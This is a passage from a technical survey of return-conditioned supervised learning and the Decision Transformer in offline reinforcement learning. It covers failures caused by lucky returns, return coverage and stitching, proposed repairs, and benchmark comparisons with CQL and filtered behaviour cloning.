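| AntMaze | 25.6 | 53.5 | 19.8 | 50.6 | 41.4 | 16.7 |
| Kitchen | 1.0 | 54.0 | – | 48.2 | 36.7 | 51.5 |

Emmons and colleagues conclude that a simple network can match much more complex methods. On the nine locomotion datasets, it comes within three points of the Decision Transformer, so most of the gain over behaviour cloning there doesn't depend on a transformer. The claim is less convincing for value-based methods, because CQL scores almost nine points higher on the same datasets. On AntMaze and Kitchen, the goal version does slightly better than the published CQL results, though CQL scored only 11.4 and 18.9 on these tasks when Emmons and colleagues ran it themselves. The goal version also benefits from the user's knowledge of what the reward is for, which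 the user has to turn into a goal.

All the methods did badly on data from robots moving at random, but CQL did best, scoring 18.6 on HalfCheetah against 3.9 for the small network. Random data are less of a problem when the network learns to reach goals, since even a random trajectory shows how to reach the places it passes through. On five other goal-reaching tasks, the small network learned from random data alone and reached 62% of its goals on average, compared with 58% for an earlier method that gathered its own data as it learned.

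These results seem to conflict with the Atari experiments, where the Decision Transformer's score in Pong fell sharply when its input was limited to the current step. But Emmons and colleagues didn't test Atari games, and many of the robot datasets come from one or two policies, whereas the Atari log mixes play from every stage of an agent's training. The medium-replay robot datasets are most like the Atari log, and the Decision Transformer's lead over the small network is largest on them, at 62.0 to 57.4. However, a gap of under five points is weak evidence that history matters.

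The small network needed careful tuning. Wider networks did better on some tasks, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped on some and hurt on others. Prediction error on held-out data was a poor guide for choosing these settings. In Kitchen, networks with nearly the same error differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4. This is a problem for offline reinforcement learning, where the user may have no other way to compare policies before deploying one.

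The target return also needed tuning. On the medium-expert data for Walker, the robot scored about 70 when Emmons and colleagues set the target to 100, and about 105 when they set it to 110. The network imitated either the medium policy or the expert and could not produce anything in between.

### The policy that the network is trained to copy

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive the policy that a return-conditioned network would learn from unlimited data. They start from the behaviour policy and consider how often it takes action a in state s and then gets a return-to-go of R. There are two ways to write this probability:

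P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) = P(R | s) × P(a | s, R)

The left side starts with the action and asks how often R follows. The right side starts with the return and asks how often a came before it. Dividing both sides by P(R | s) gives the policy, which is an instance of Bayes' rule:

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The network therefore multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by a ratio. The ratio is above 1 if the action makes the requested return more likely than usual, and below 1 if it makes that return less likely. In the Decision Transformer, s includes the recent history as well as the current state.

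Suppose that on the grid with a fixed goal, 30% of episodes begin with a move towards the goal and half of those reach it, while none of the others do. The chance of a return of 1 is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 overall and 0.5 after a first move towards the goal. If the user asks for a return of 1, the probability of that move is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 1, so the agent always makes it.

The formula contains the probability of one particular return, whereas an action value is an average over all the returns that might follow, so the two can rank actions differently. P(R | s, a) also assumes that the behaviour policy makes all the later choices, even though the trained agent may make better ones. If the requested return never occurs in the data, P(R | s) is zero and the formula is undefined. The network still outputs an action, but which one depends on how the network generalises, as happened when Emmons and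 colleagues asked for returns between those of the two Walker policies.

### Returns that come from luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a one-step gambling problem to show how conditioning on the return can fail. The behaviour policy chooses each of three actions a third of the time. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. Gamble A gives 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that its average reward is −2.5. Gamble B also has a negative average reward, and it never gives exactly 1. The table shows the probability of each action given a return of 1, calculated with Bayes' rule.

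| Action | Behaviour probability | Chance of a return of 1 | Product | Probability when asked for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gamble A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Gamble B | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The agent's average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although it could have received 1 every time. More data would not help, because the network would only learn the same probabilities more accurately. The examples labelled with a return of 1 include the gambles that won and leave out the ones that lost, so gambling looks like a reliable way to get 1. Filtered behaviour cloning has the same problem when it keeps the lucky gambles, but a value-based method avoids it by averaging the wins and losses of each action.

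Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this problem. Its best average was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs, while CQL always earned 1.

Asking for a higher return can lower the average return the agent gets. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 10 and one that gives 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. If the user asks for 100, the highest return in the data, the agent always chooses the second action and averages 1.

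A user who knew the odds could ask for 10 instead. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no target works. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1; otherwise the reward is 0. The behaviour policy takes the better action only 10% of the time. Cases where the better action gets a reward of 1 make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the data, and cases where the worse action does make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A network asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while always taking the better action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and asking for that gives an average of about 0.11.

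Conditioning on the return still helps here, since the behaviour policy earns only 0.18. It falls short because the bad action, though it rarely succeeds, is so common in the data that it accounts for as many successes as the good action.

Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks hide this problem. Atari games and the simulated robots are deterministic or close to it, so a sequence of actions that worked once will probably work again. Repeating the same actions is much less reliable when driving a car or having a conversation.

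### Conditions for a guarantee

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove how far the achieved return can fall below the target. Their Theorem 1 covers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and it makes three assumptions:

- From every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with probability at least α. This is return coverage.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. For each state and action there is one expected reward and next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
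- The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer's usual acting loop.

With unlimited data and a network able to represent the ideal policy, it follows that:

target return − average return achieved ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

In the example with the good action and the bad action, H is 1 and ε is 0.1. The behaviour policy gets a return of 1 with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so α is 0.18. The bound is 0.1 × (1/0.18 + 2), or about 0.76, and the actual shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

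If the environment is deterministic, ε is 0 and there is no shortfall. The agent then achieves any return that the behaviour policy has some chance of achieving from every starting state, and a user who asks for the best possible return gets an optimal policy. The user has to know that return, which value-based methods don't require.

With even a little randomness, the guarantee becomes useless for long episodes. If H = 50, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.001 × 102 × 2,500 = 255, but the return can't exceed 50. Real performance may be much better than the bound guarantees. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use one-step examples to show that the bound can't be improved much in general, but these examples are weak evidence about a typical long episode.

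The second assumption also requires each reward to match a fixed number exactly, so the slightest noise in a continuous reward violates it. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* by allowing rewards close to that number. Under several further assumptions, they prove that the gap between target and achieved return consists mostly of a small bias and an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories.

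Wachi and colleagues also measured the gap between target and result in a version of the Decision Transformer that takes targets for both reward and safety cost. The agent exceeded its cost target on some tasks and was far more cautious than necessary on others. They therefore choose the targets through careful trial runs, using a statistical model to predict which ones are safe to try. This works only if the user can run the policy in the real environment before settling on a target.

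### Separating the agent's choices from luck

Paster and colleagues propose conditioning on an outcome that doesn't depend on luck. They prove that, with unlimited data, a network can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. In the gambling problem, a return of 1 does give extra information, because every gamble that returns 1 is a winning one. The agent's choice of action does not, because knowing that the agent gambled doesn't reveal whether it won.

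Their method, ESPER, finds suitable outcomes automatically:

1. A network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the next state.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the same trajectories, with the average return of the cluster as its input in place of the actual return.

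In the gambling problem, the clusters might correspond to the three actions. Every use of gamble A would then have the label −2.5, whether it won or lost. Only the safe action would have the label 1, so an agent asked for 1 would always choose it.

Paster and colleagues compared the methods on this problem and two games, Connect Four and 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Part of the data comes from a player who always plays there, so the opponent's lapses probably account for some of that player's wins. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones, and new tiles appear at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it makes a tile of 128. The table shows each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

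| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The paper's results table lists 0.8 for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. The Decision Transformer ranks above CQL if the higher figure is used and below it if the lower one is, while ESPER outperforms both methods in either case.

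ESPER also followed its targets more closely. In the game 2048, the user could set it to win anywhere from 30% to 80% of games. Training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them brought ESPER closer to its targets but, as the gambling example would suggest, made no difference to the ordinary Decision Transformer.

The method needs a fairly accurate model of how the environment behaves. The two networks in the first step train against each other, which makes the results sensitive to the settings, and different runs can produce different clusters.

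Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER removes information about random state changes but not about randomness in the rewards. They add that it still conditions on a single number. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right for the same average return, both routes get the same label, and the policy may mix them.

Dichotomy of Control conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future, which covers the next 20 steps in the paper's experiments. The summary may contain information about the agent's later actions, but given the history and current action, it must add no information about the next reward or state. A separate network estimates the average return for each summary. To act, the program samples many possible summaries and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate, so the user doesn't need to choose a target return.

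Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates equal the agent's actual average returns if the networks fit perfectly and the data reflect the true environment. They tested the method with 1,000 samples on the problem with one good and one bad action, and it came close to the best possible reward at every value of ε they tried. Return conditioning and filtered behaviour cloning always chose between the actions at random.

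"Dichotomy of Control" also reports results on FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. With fairly good data, its method and the Decision Transformer did about equally well. When 70% of the behaviour policy's actions were random, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy.

### When high returns are too rare

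Removing the effects of luck leaves the problem of return coverage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an environment with no randomness in which return conditioning still needs an enormous amount of data.

The example is like a choice between two rooms. In each room, one action gives a reward and keeps the agent there, while the other ends all further reward. The reward is 1 per step in the rich room and 0.5 in the poor room. The behaviour policy enters each room half the time. It takes the rewarded action 10% of the time in the rich room and 50% in the poor one.

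Suppose the user asks for a return of 3. In the rich room this takes three earning actions in a row, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. In the poor room it takes six, with probability 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. Most episodes with a return of 3 therefore come from the poor room, so the agent goes there. The same is true of every positive return the poor room can produce.

In a 20-step episode, the poor room can never yield a return above 10, so the user has to request a higher return to send the agent to the rich room. But such a return requires more than ten rewarded actions in a row, each with a 10% chance, so fewer than one recorded episode in 10 billion will reach it. In general, for episodes of H steps, the number of recorded episodes needed grows at least as fast as 10 to the power H/2.

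Temporal-difference learning needs far less, because it learns from single steps. About one episode in 20 contains the earning action in the rich room. Those steps show that the action gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same room. The algorithm can then compute the value of repeating the action many times, although no recorded episode does so.

Filtered behaviour cloning has the same difficulty as return conditioning because it would have to keep an equally tiny fraction of the data. For return conditioning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the loss from having limited data shrinks at least as fast as the inverse of the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many trajectories. The bound for a practical value-based algorithm shrinks more slowly, with the inverse of the fifth root, but it doesn't contain the factor 1/α, which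 can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

They tested neural networks for the same effect by simulating a point moving on a plane. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was in the centre. When the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal, return conditioning worked well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. It had trouble when the only reward was at the goal. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, almost every walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained inside, and neither the Decision Transformer nor the small network achieved a positive return.

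Return conditioning can still be the better choice when the data are scarce but good. In a task with a simulated hand and a pen, the Decision Transformer beat value-based methods using 25 human demonstrations. The performance of those methods recovered when Brandfonbrener and colleagues used 5,000 expert trajectories instead.

### Stitching

In the two-room problem, excellent trajectories are possible but extremely rare. Sometimes the behaviour policies never produce a good trajectory from the required starting point, and the agent has to stitch one together.

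Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small example with three states, A, B and C. Each episode has two steps, and the only reward is 1 for taking the good action in C. In the recorded episodes, an agent that starts in A goes to C half the time and always takes the bad action there. An agent that starts in B always goes to C and takes the good action. The trained agent starts in A, so its best plan is to go to C and then take the good action.

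Temporal-difference learning finds this plan easily. It learns from the episodes that began in B that C has a value of 1. The step from A to C gives no reward, so its value is 0 + 1 = 1. The update uses only the value of C, regardless of which episodes that value came from.

A return-conditioned network has no training example of a return of 1 from A. If the user sets the target to 0, the agent goes to C half the time, and it takes the bad action there because the target is still 0. Raising the target to 1 at C would help a network whose input is only the current state and the target, but the usual acting loop doesn't do this. Even if it did, the agent would still reach C only half the time. For a Decision Transformer, the higher target may not be enough, because the context includes the earlier state A, and every episode in the data that went from A to C ended with the bad action.

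A trained network might still generalise correctly, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with the moving point. In an easy dataset, some trajectories went up from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. The small network did almost as well as the value-based methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept copying the trajectories that went from the start to the top. When the researchers added trajectories that went from the start to the right, away from the goal, the small network failed too. This suggests that it had succeeded earlier only because the most common behaviour happened to lead in a useful direction.

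*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) explains stitching as a problem of generalisation. A goal-reaching network trains on states paired with goals from the same trajectory. If one behaviour policy goes from state 2 to state 3 and another from state 3 to state 4, the network never sees state 2 paired with state 4. Collecting more data from the same policies won't produce that pair. The usual guarantees of supervised learning don't apply to it either, because they cover only new examples from the training distribution.

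This seems to conflict with the AntMaze results of Emmons and colleagues, whose small network scored 53.5 when conditioned on goals and 25.6 when conditioned on returns. They suggest that the goal's location helps the network combine routes. Ghugare and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They found that most of the test pairs in the D4RL maze datasets already occur together in the training data, so a good score doesn't require stitching. Filtered behaviour cloning's score of 41.4 supports this explanation, because the method copies only the successful trajectories and has no explicit mechanism for joining them.

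They then built new datasets for the same mazes, in which each behaviour policy stayed within its own region. The test required the agent to travel from one region to another, and both the Decision Transformer and the small network had low success rates. In the mazes where the agent is a simple point, ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and adding layers made no difference. The few successes show that stitching is possible for these networks, but Ghugare and colleagues attribute them to accidental patterns in the data.

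In the graph experiment of Chen and colleagues, some of the Decision Transformer's paths matched no recorded walk, but this was an easier test. A single random policy produced all the walks, so how the agent reached a node gave no misleading information about what should happen next. The model also set a new, optimistic target at every node, and the three-state example would need that kind of change at C.

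Ghugare and colleagues propose creating the missing pairs artificially. Suppose one trajectory goes from a state to a goal, and another passes close to that goal before continuing elsewhere. Their program replaces the original goal with a later state from the second trajectory and keeps the recorded action, which should still be a good first step. In the new mazes, this improved the small network's success rate on five of six tasks.

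They also tried the idea on tasks where the agent sees images. In one, each recorded policy collects one of two keys, and the user asks for a return of 2, which no recorded trajectory achieves. The extra examples improved the small network on all four image tasks and the Decision Transformer on three. But the method needs a way to measure which states are close together. Comparing images pixel by pixel was good enough in these experiments, but two states can look alike even when no short path connects them.

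## 2022–2026: repairs to the Decision Transformer and tests against simpler methods

Ghugare and colleagues tried to improve stitching by adding artificial examples to the training data. Other researchers have changed the return labels, the targets the agent gets while acting, or the transformer itself. Most of these repairs raise scores on the D4RL robot tasks, but the largest gains come from methods that restore the learned values the original Decision Transformer left out. Two groups also tested the original model against simpler methods, and the second found that cloning the best recorded episodes works about as well.

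### New targets for stitching

In the three-state example, every recorded episode that starts in A has a return of 0, although episodes from B show that C can lead to a return of 1. The Q-learning Decision Transformer (2023) learns action values from the dataset, uses them to relabel the recorded returns, and trains a Decision Transformer on the result. The step from A to C can then have a label of 1, because that is the learned value of C.

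The Elastic Decision Transformer (2023) instead varies the length of the history it uses as it acts. If it drops A from the context on reaching C, it no longer conditions on the state that preceded the bad action in the data.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, point out that neither method comes with a proof that it can stitch. They offer one for a method called R²CSL, which needs no temporal-difference learning. Instead of subtracting each reward from an initial target, R²CSL sets a fresh target at every step:

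1. One network learns to predict actions from states and returns, as usual.
2. A second network estimates the highest return-to-go in the data from each state and time step.
3. At each step of an episode, the first network gets this estimate as its target.

At C, the target is now 1, so a network takes the good action if it reads only the current state and the target. At A, the highest recorded return is still 0, so the agent goes to C only half the time. Its average return rises from 0 to 0.5, out of a possible 1. Liu and colleagues prove that a version that looks more steps ahead can find the best policy the data support.

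With continuous states, the same state may never appear twice in the data, so the second network can't look up the maximum return, but it can learn a high quantile of the returns. Suppose 10% of the recorded returns from some state are 1 and the rest are 0. The 0.95 quantile is 1, but the 0.85 quantile is 0. The rarer the good trajectories are, the higher the quantile has to be. In a simulated maze where 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, the agent learned to stitch with a quantile of 0.95 but not with 0.85. When only 1% reached it, 0.90 failed and 0.99 worked.

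Liu and colleagues ran each method five times on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. With the small network of Emmons and colleagues, R²CSL averaged 66.9, while three fixed targets gave averages between 54.5 and 58.2. Emmons and colleagues had reached 71.7 by tuning the target, so R²CSL's main benefit seems to be that the user no longer has to search for one. With a Decision Transformer, R²CSL averaged 76.5, compared with 74.7 for the original. More than half of that gain came from one dataset, Walker on medium data.

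R²CSL hardly helped in AntMaze: in the two medium-sized mazes, the small network with R²CSL scored at most 0.5 out of 100. R²CSL also does not correct for luck. In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 10 and a 1% chance of 100, it would set the target to 100, so the agent would choose the gamble.

### Getting the return the user asked for

Some users want a particular return rather than the highest one, for example to create a game opponent for beginners. Chen and colleagues reported that the returns achieved closely matched the targets on several tasks, but the match was weaker in later measurements. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained a Decision Transformer on mixed-quality data from a simulated four-legged robot and tested it with a range of target returns, all of which it exceeded by a wide margin.

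Tanaka and colleagues blame the attention mechanism. In the first layer, the state tokens received most of the attention weight, leaving little for the returns. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what affects a prediction, but a repair based on this diagnosis reduced the error.

Their model keeps the returns in a separate sequence and brings them into each layer in two ways. In one, every state or action token attends to the return tokens alone, so the states can't take any of the weight. In the other, a small network turns each step's return-to-go into a scale γ and a shift β, and the layer uses them to change the state vector s of that step (it treats actions in the same way):

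new s = (1 + γ) × normalised s + β

Tanaka and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced target returns, from near the bottom of the recorded returns to near the top, and trained each model three times. The table gives the average gap between the target and the actual return, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100.

| Data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
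|---|---|---|
| Four robots, medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Four robots, medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Four robots, medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |
| Four Atari games | 67.2 | 21.0 |

The repair helps least on the medium data, where a single policy produced every episode. For HalfCheetah, the gap fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Using the return tokens better can't make up for data with few examples of how behaviour should change with the target return.

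Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, use learned values to supply what the data lack. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, requires that raising the target return not lower the estimated value of the chosen action. During training, the program adds a random amount to all the return tokens in a sequence and compares the model's new actions with its old ones. For example, if raising the targets by 500 lowers the action's estimated value from 40 to 37, the loss gets a penalty of 3. A rise to 42 adds no penalty.

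Temporal-difference learning produces the action values while the policy trains. Each update uses the next action that the policy would choose with a higher target, so the values describe better behaviour than the average in the dataset. The values would stay close to those of the behaviour policy if the target were not increased, while a very large increase would make the update resemble Q-learning restricted to actions that the data support.

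Yang and Zhang trained each model five times on the nine locomotion datasets. They measured the error as the root-mean-square gap between target and achieved returns, using targets across the whole range of D4RL returns. QT and QCS are earlier methods that add learned values to a return-conditioned model.

| Method | Average score with a high target | Error in following targets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
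| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | – | 18.6 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

(The first score is higher than the original 74.7 because the paper lists 79.4 for Walker on medium-replay data, where Chen and colleagues have 66.6.)

QT and QCS get high scores but are the worst at matching the target return, because they push the model towards high-value actions whatever target the user sets. Q-ALIGN DT scores well and also matches the target well. It scored 85.6 and 76.2 in the medium-sized AntMaze tasks, where the Decision Transformer scored 4.3 and 1.2.

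The error measure is hard to interpret because many of the targets are higher than any return in the data. A robot that scored 42 whatever the target would have an error of about 30 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The Decision Transformer's error on the medium HalfCheetah data is 29.2, and its usual score there is about 42, so it may hardly be responding to the target. The choice of targets may also explain why the two papers disagree about HalfCheetah on medium-replay data. The Return-Aligned model had a much smaller error than the Decision Transformer in Tanaka and colleagues' test, which kept targets within the recorded returns, but a larger one in Yang and Zhang's (50.2 against 30.9).

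### Whether earlier targets matter

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that the Decision Transformer needs only the latest return-to-go in its context. Successive returns-to-go differ by the reward in between. In the earlier example with returns-to-go of 3, 3 and 2, the differences are 0 and 1, which are the first two rewards. The full list therefore holds the same information as the latest return-to-go plus the past rewards. In a standard partially observable problem, an agent works out the hidden state from its observations and actions, so the past rewards add no information.

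This argument holds only if the observations contain all the information in the rewards. On the grid with a hidden goal, for example, the reward is the only sign that the agent has found the goal. Wang and colleagues accept that past rewards matter in such problems, but they would add them to the observations instead of giving them separate tokens.

The Decoupled Decision Transformer takes only observations and actions as its input sequence. The latest return-to-go sets a scale and shift for the output vector that predicts the action, much as in the Return-Aligned model. This makes the sequence a third shorter. Because the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, it falls to about four-ninths of what it was.

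To test the argument separately from the new design, Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary Decision Transformer with the earlier returns hidden. Its scores on the nine locomotion datasets changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, and its average rose from 75.0 to 75.3. The Decoupled Decision Transformer averaged 82.6. The earlier returns seem to be redundant on these tasks, but they do little harm, although the paper claims that they impair performance. Nearly all of the improvement must come from the new way of supplying the latest return, and close to half of the gain comes from Hopper on medium data.

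*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, limits the claim further. It tested Adroit, a set of D4RL tasks in which a simulated hand uses objects such as a pen or a hammer. The scale-and-shift design worked poorly there. The best results came from letting the states draw on the returns across the whole context, perhaps because sudden changes in reward mark events that are hard to detect from the state. The paper reports an average score of 53.1, against 32.2 for the Decision Transformer, but that average uses the best of eight designs for each task. The best single design averaged 48.3.

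### Learning from new episodes

All these methods learn from a fixed dataset. The Online Decision Transformer (2022) adds a second stage, in which the trained model acts in the environment and keeps learning from the results. As in upside-down reinforcement learning, episodes that miss their target are still useful examples. Later versions add reinforcement-learning updates to this stage, and one from 2026 uses only those updates.

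### The 2023 comparison: when to prefer the Decision Transformer

In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues compared the original Decision Transformer with CQL and behaviour cloning. They trained every method five times on each dataset. Besides D4RL, they used Robomimic, in which a robot arm does jobs such as lifting a cube or moving a can. Its data come from partly trained agents and from people controlling the arm. The D4RL figures below are average scores, and the Robomimic figures are success rates in per cent.

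| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, usual rewards | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL locomotion, all reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, agent data, frequent rewards | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, agent data, reward only for success | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, skilled person | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robomimic, least skilled people | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |
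| Maze2D, frequent rewards | 27.9 | 49.6 | – |
| Maze2D, reward only at the goal | 6.7 | 19.9 | – |

Bhargava and colleagues recommend the Decision Transformer when rewards are sparse or the data are poor. The locomotion and Robomimic results support this, but the maze results don't. In Maze2D, where a point moves through a maze, CQL did better even when the only reward was at the goal. Sparse rewards make learning harder for CQL, but the Decision Transformer can be at a greater disadvantage when it has to stitch together parts of different trajectories.

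Bhargava and colleagues also ranked the D4RL trajectories by return and trained on different shares of them. CQL reached its best score with about the top 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's. When they trained on the worst trajectories instead, the Decision Transformer learned faster than CQL on medium-replay data and at about the same rate on medium-expert data.

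They also recommend using CQL when the environment is very random and the data are poor. To test this, they added noise to the trained robots' actions. With medium-expert data and moderate noise, all three methods lost a similar share of their score. With medium-replay data and stronger noise, CQL lost the least. But they added the noise only during the final test, so it did not affect the returns recorded in the training data. The experiment therefore measures how well a robot copes with disturbances, not the failure that Paster and colleagues described, where a model learns from lucky returns in its training data.

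### The 2025 comparison: filtered behaviour cloning

Bhargava and colleagues trained behaviour cloning on the best part of each D4RL dataset and found that it performed best with the top 20% to 40%, but their main comparison used the version trained on all the data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward experiments and added filtered behaviour cloning, trained on the top 10% of D4RL trajectories by return and, for Robomimic, only the successful ones. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the same filtered data. Each result is an average over five training runs.

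| D4RL locomotion, all reward at the end | Filtered behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | Filtered Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 60.8 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| Medium-replay | 69.4 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 49.0 |
| Medium-expert | 104.6 | 104.3 | 98.0 | 29.4 |
| **Average** | **78.2** | **75.4** | **72.9** | **40.8** |

Filtered behaviour cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets. On the two Robomimic tasks with data from partly trained agents, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the Decision Transformer and 91% for the filtered Decision Transformer. It also used about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

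These leads are small. Scores for the same method on the same dataset often varied by 10 points or more between training runs, and most of the D4RL lead comes from Hopper on medium-replay data. Omori and colleagues' Decision Transformer scored 71.6 there, while Bhargava and colleagues' scored 82.2. Using the 2023 scores for the Decision Transformer reduces the average lead from 2.8 points to 1.6. On Robomimic, the two methods are less than a point apart. The evidence that the two methods perform equally well is stronger than the evidence that filtered behaviour cloning is better.

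The two papers agree that the Decision Transformer beats CQL on these sparse-reward tasks, but they disagree about which baseline it should have to beat. Omori and colleagues argue that when the only reward comes at the end, the return token just marks each trajectory as good or bad, and that a filter does the same thing. On Robomimic, both groups limited the Decision Transformer to a single step of context, so it had no earlier steps to use.

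Omori and colleagues ran no experiments with frequent rewards, relying on earlier papers instead. But their D4RL score of about 78 for filtered behaviour cloning should also hold with the usual rewards, which would put it close to the Decision Transformer's 77.5 and below CQL's 83.6. Moving all the reward to the last step doesn't change an episode's return, so the filter keeps the same trajectories, and behaviour cloning ignores the rewards.

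The repaired models may do better. The Decoupled Decision Transformer scored 82.6 and Q-ALIGN DT scored 95.2, both above 78, though the scores come from different experiments. The main comparisons in the three 2026 papers leave out filtered behaviour cloning, so they don't directly address Omori and colleagues' question.

### Choosing a method in late 2026

For a robot with direct measurements of its state, filtered behaviour cloning is a sensible first choice if the data contain plenty of good episodes and chance has little effect on returns. It takes little compute and needs no target return. If skilled people produced the data, filtering may be unnecessary.

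The evidence favours learned values when the agent has to combine parts of poor episodes because good ones are missing, and also when chance has a large effect on returns. In the second case, ESPER and similar methods offer an alternative.

The case for a return-conditioned transformer is stronger with images and limited data, because filtered behaviour cloning did badly in Chen and colleagues' Atari experiments. Omori and colleagues tested no image tasks. A return-conditioned transformer is also useful when one agent has to perform at several levels, because filtered behaviour cloning produces only one policy. That use requires checking how closely the returns match their targets, since a high score doesn't guarantee a close match.

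Q-ALIGN DT has the strongest published results of the repaired models, but its results so far come from simulated robots and mazes. It also depends on temporal-difference learning, so anyone who chose the Decision Transformer to avoid estimating values would have to estimate them to use it. In AntMaze, it needed implicit Q-learning to get reliable values.

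## 2022–2026: one sequence model for many games, robots and texts

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers trained a separate Decision Transformer for each task. A single language model, by contrast, learned from all kinds of text and kept improving as developers added parameters and data. In 2022, groups at Google Research and DeepMind tested whether agents would benefit from the same approach. The Google group kept the target return, while the DeepMind group replaced it with a filter on the training data.

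### Forty-one Atari games in one network

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network to play 41 Atari games. Like Chen and colleagues, they used DQN logs, but they took 100 million steps per game instead of 500,000 and kept the poor play.

With 41 games, it's impractical for the user to set the target return, because a good return in one game may be impossible in another. Lee and colleagues therefore had the model predict it. They wrote each step as image, return, action, reward, so the model receives the image before it predicts the return. An image takes 36 tokens and a whole step takes 39. The context holds four steps, or 156 tokens.

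Returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100. If the model simply sampled from its predictions, it would ask for typical returns and play at a typical level. During play, the program therefore multiplies the predicted probability of each return R by

exp(10 × (R + 20) / 120)

and samples a target from the result. The model then picks an action to go with that target, and the process repeats at the next step.

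Suppose the model gives a return of 10 a probability of 95% and a return of 70 a probability of 5%. The formula multiplies the odds of 70 against 10 by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the probability of 70 to about 89%. As with the return prior in the graph example, the model's probabilities keep the target realistic. Kumar, Peng and Levine had derived the same weighting in 2019 (β is 12 in this example).

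The method would also favour high returns that came from luck. These experiments barely test for it, because Lee and colleagues left out the random action repeats that researchers often add to Atari games.

The largest model, with 200 million parameters, scored 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the play it learned from. Both figures are averages over the middle half of the games, so they leave out the worst failures. The table gives raw scores for five of the games. The second column shows the same transformer without returns, and the last shows a form of Q-learning that trained one network by playing all the games.

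| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Q-learning with fresh play |
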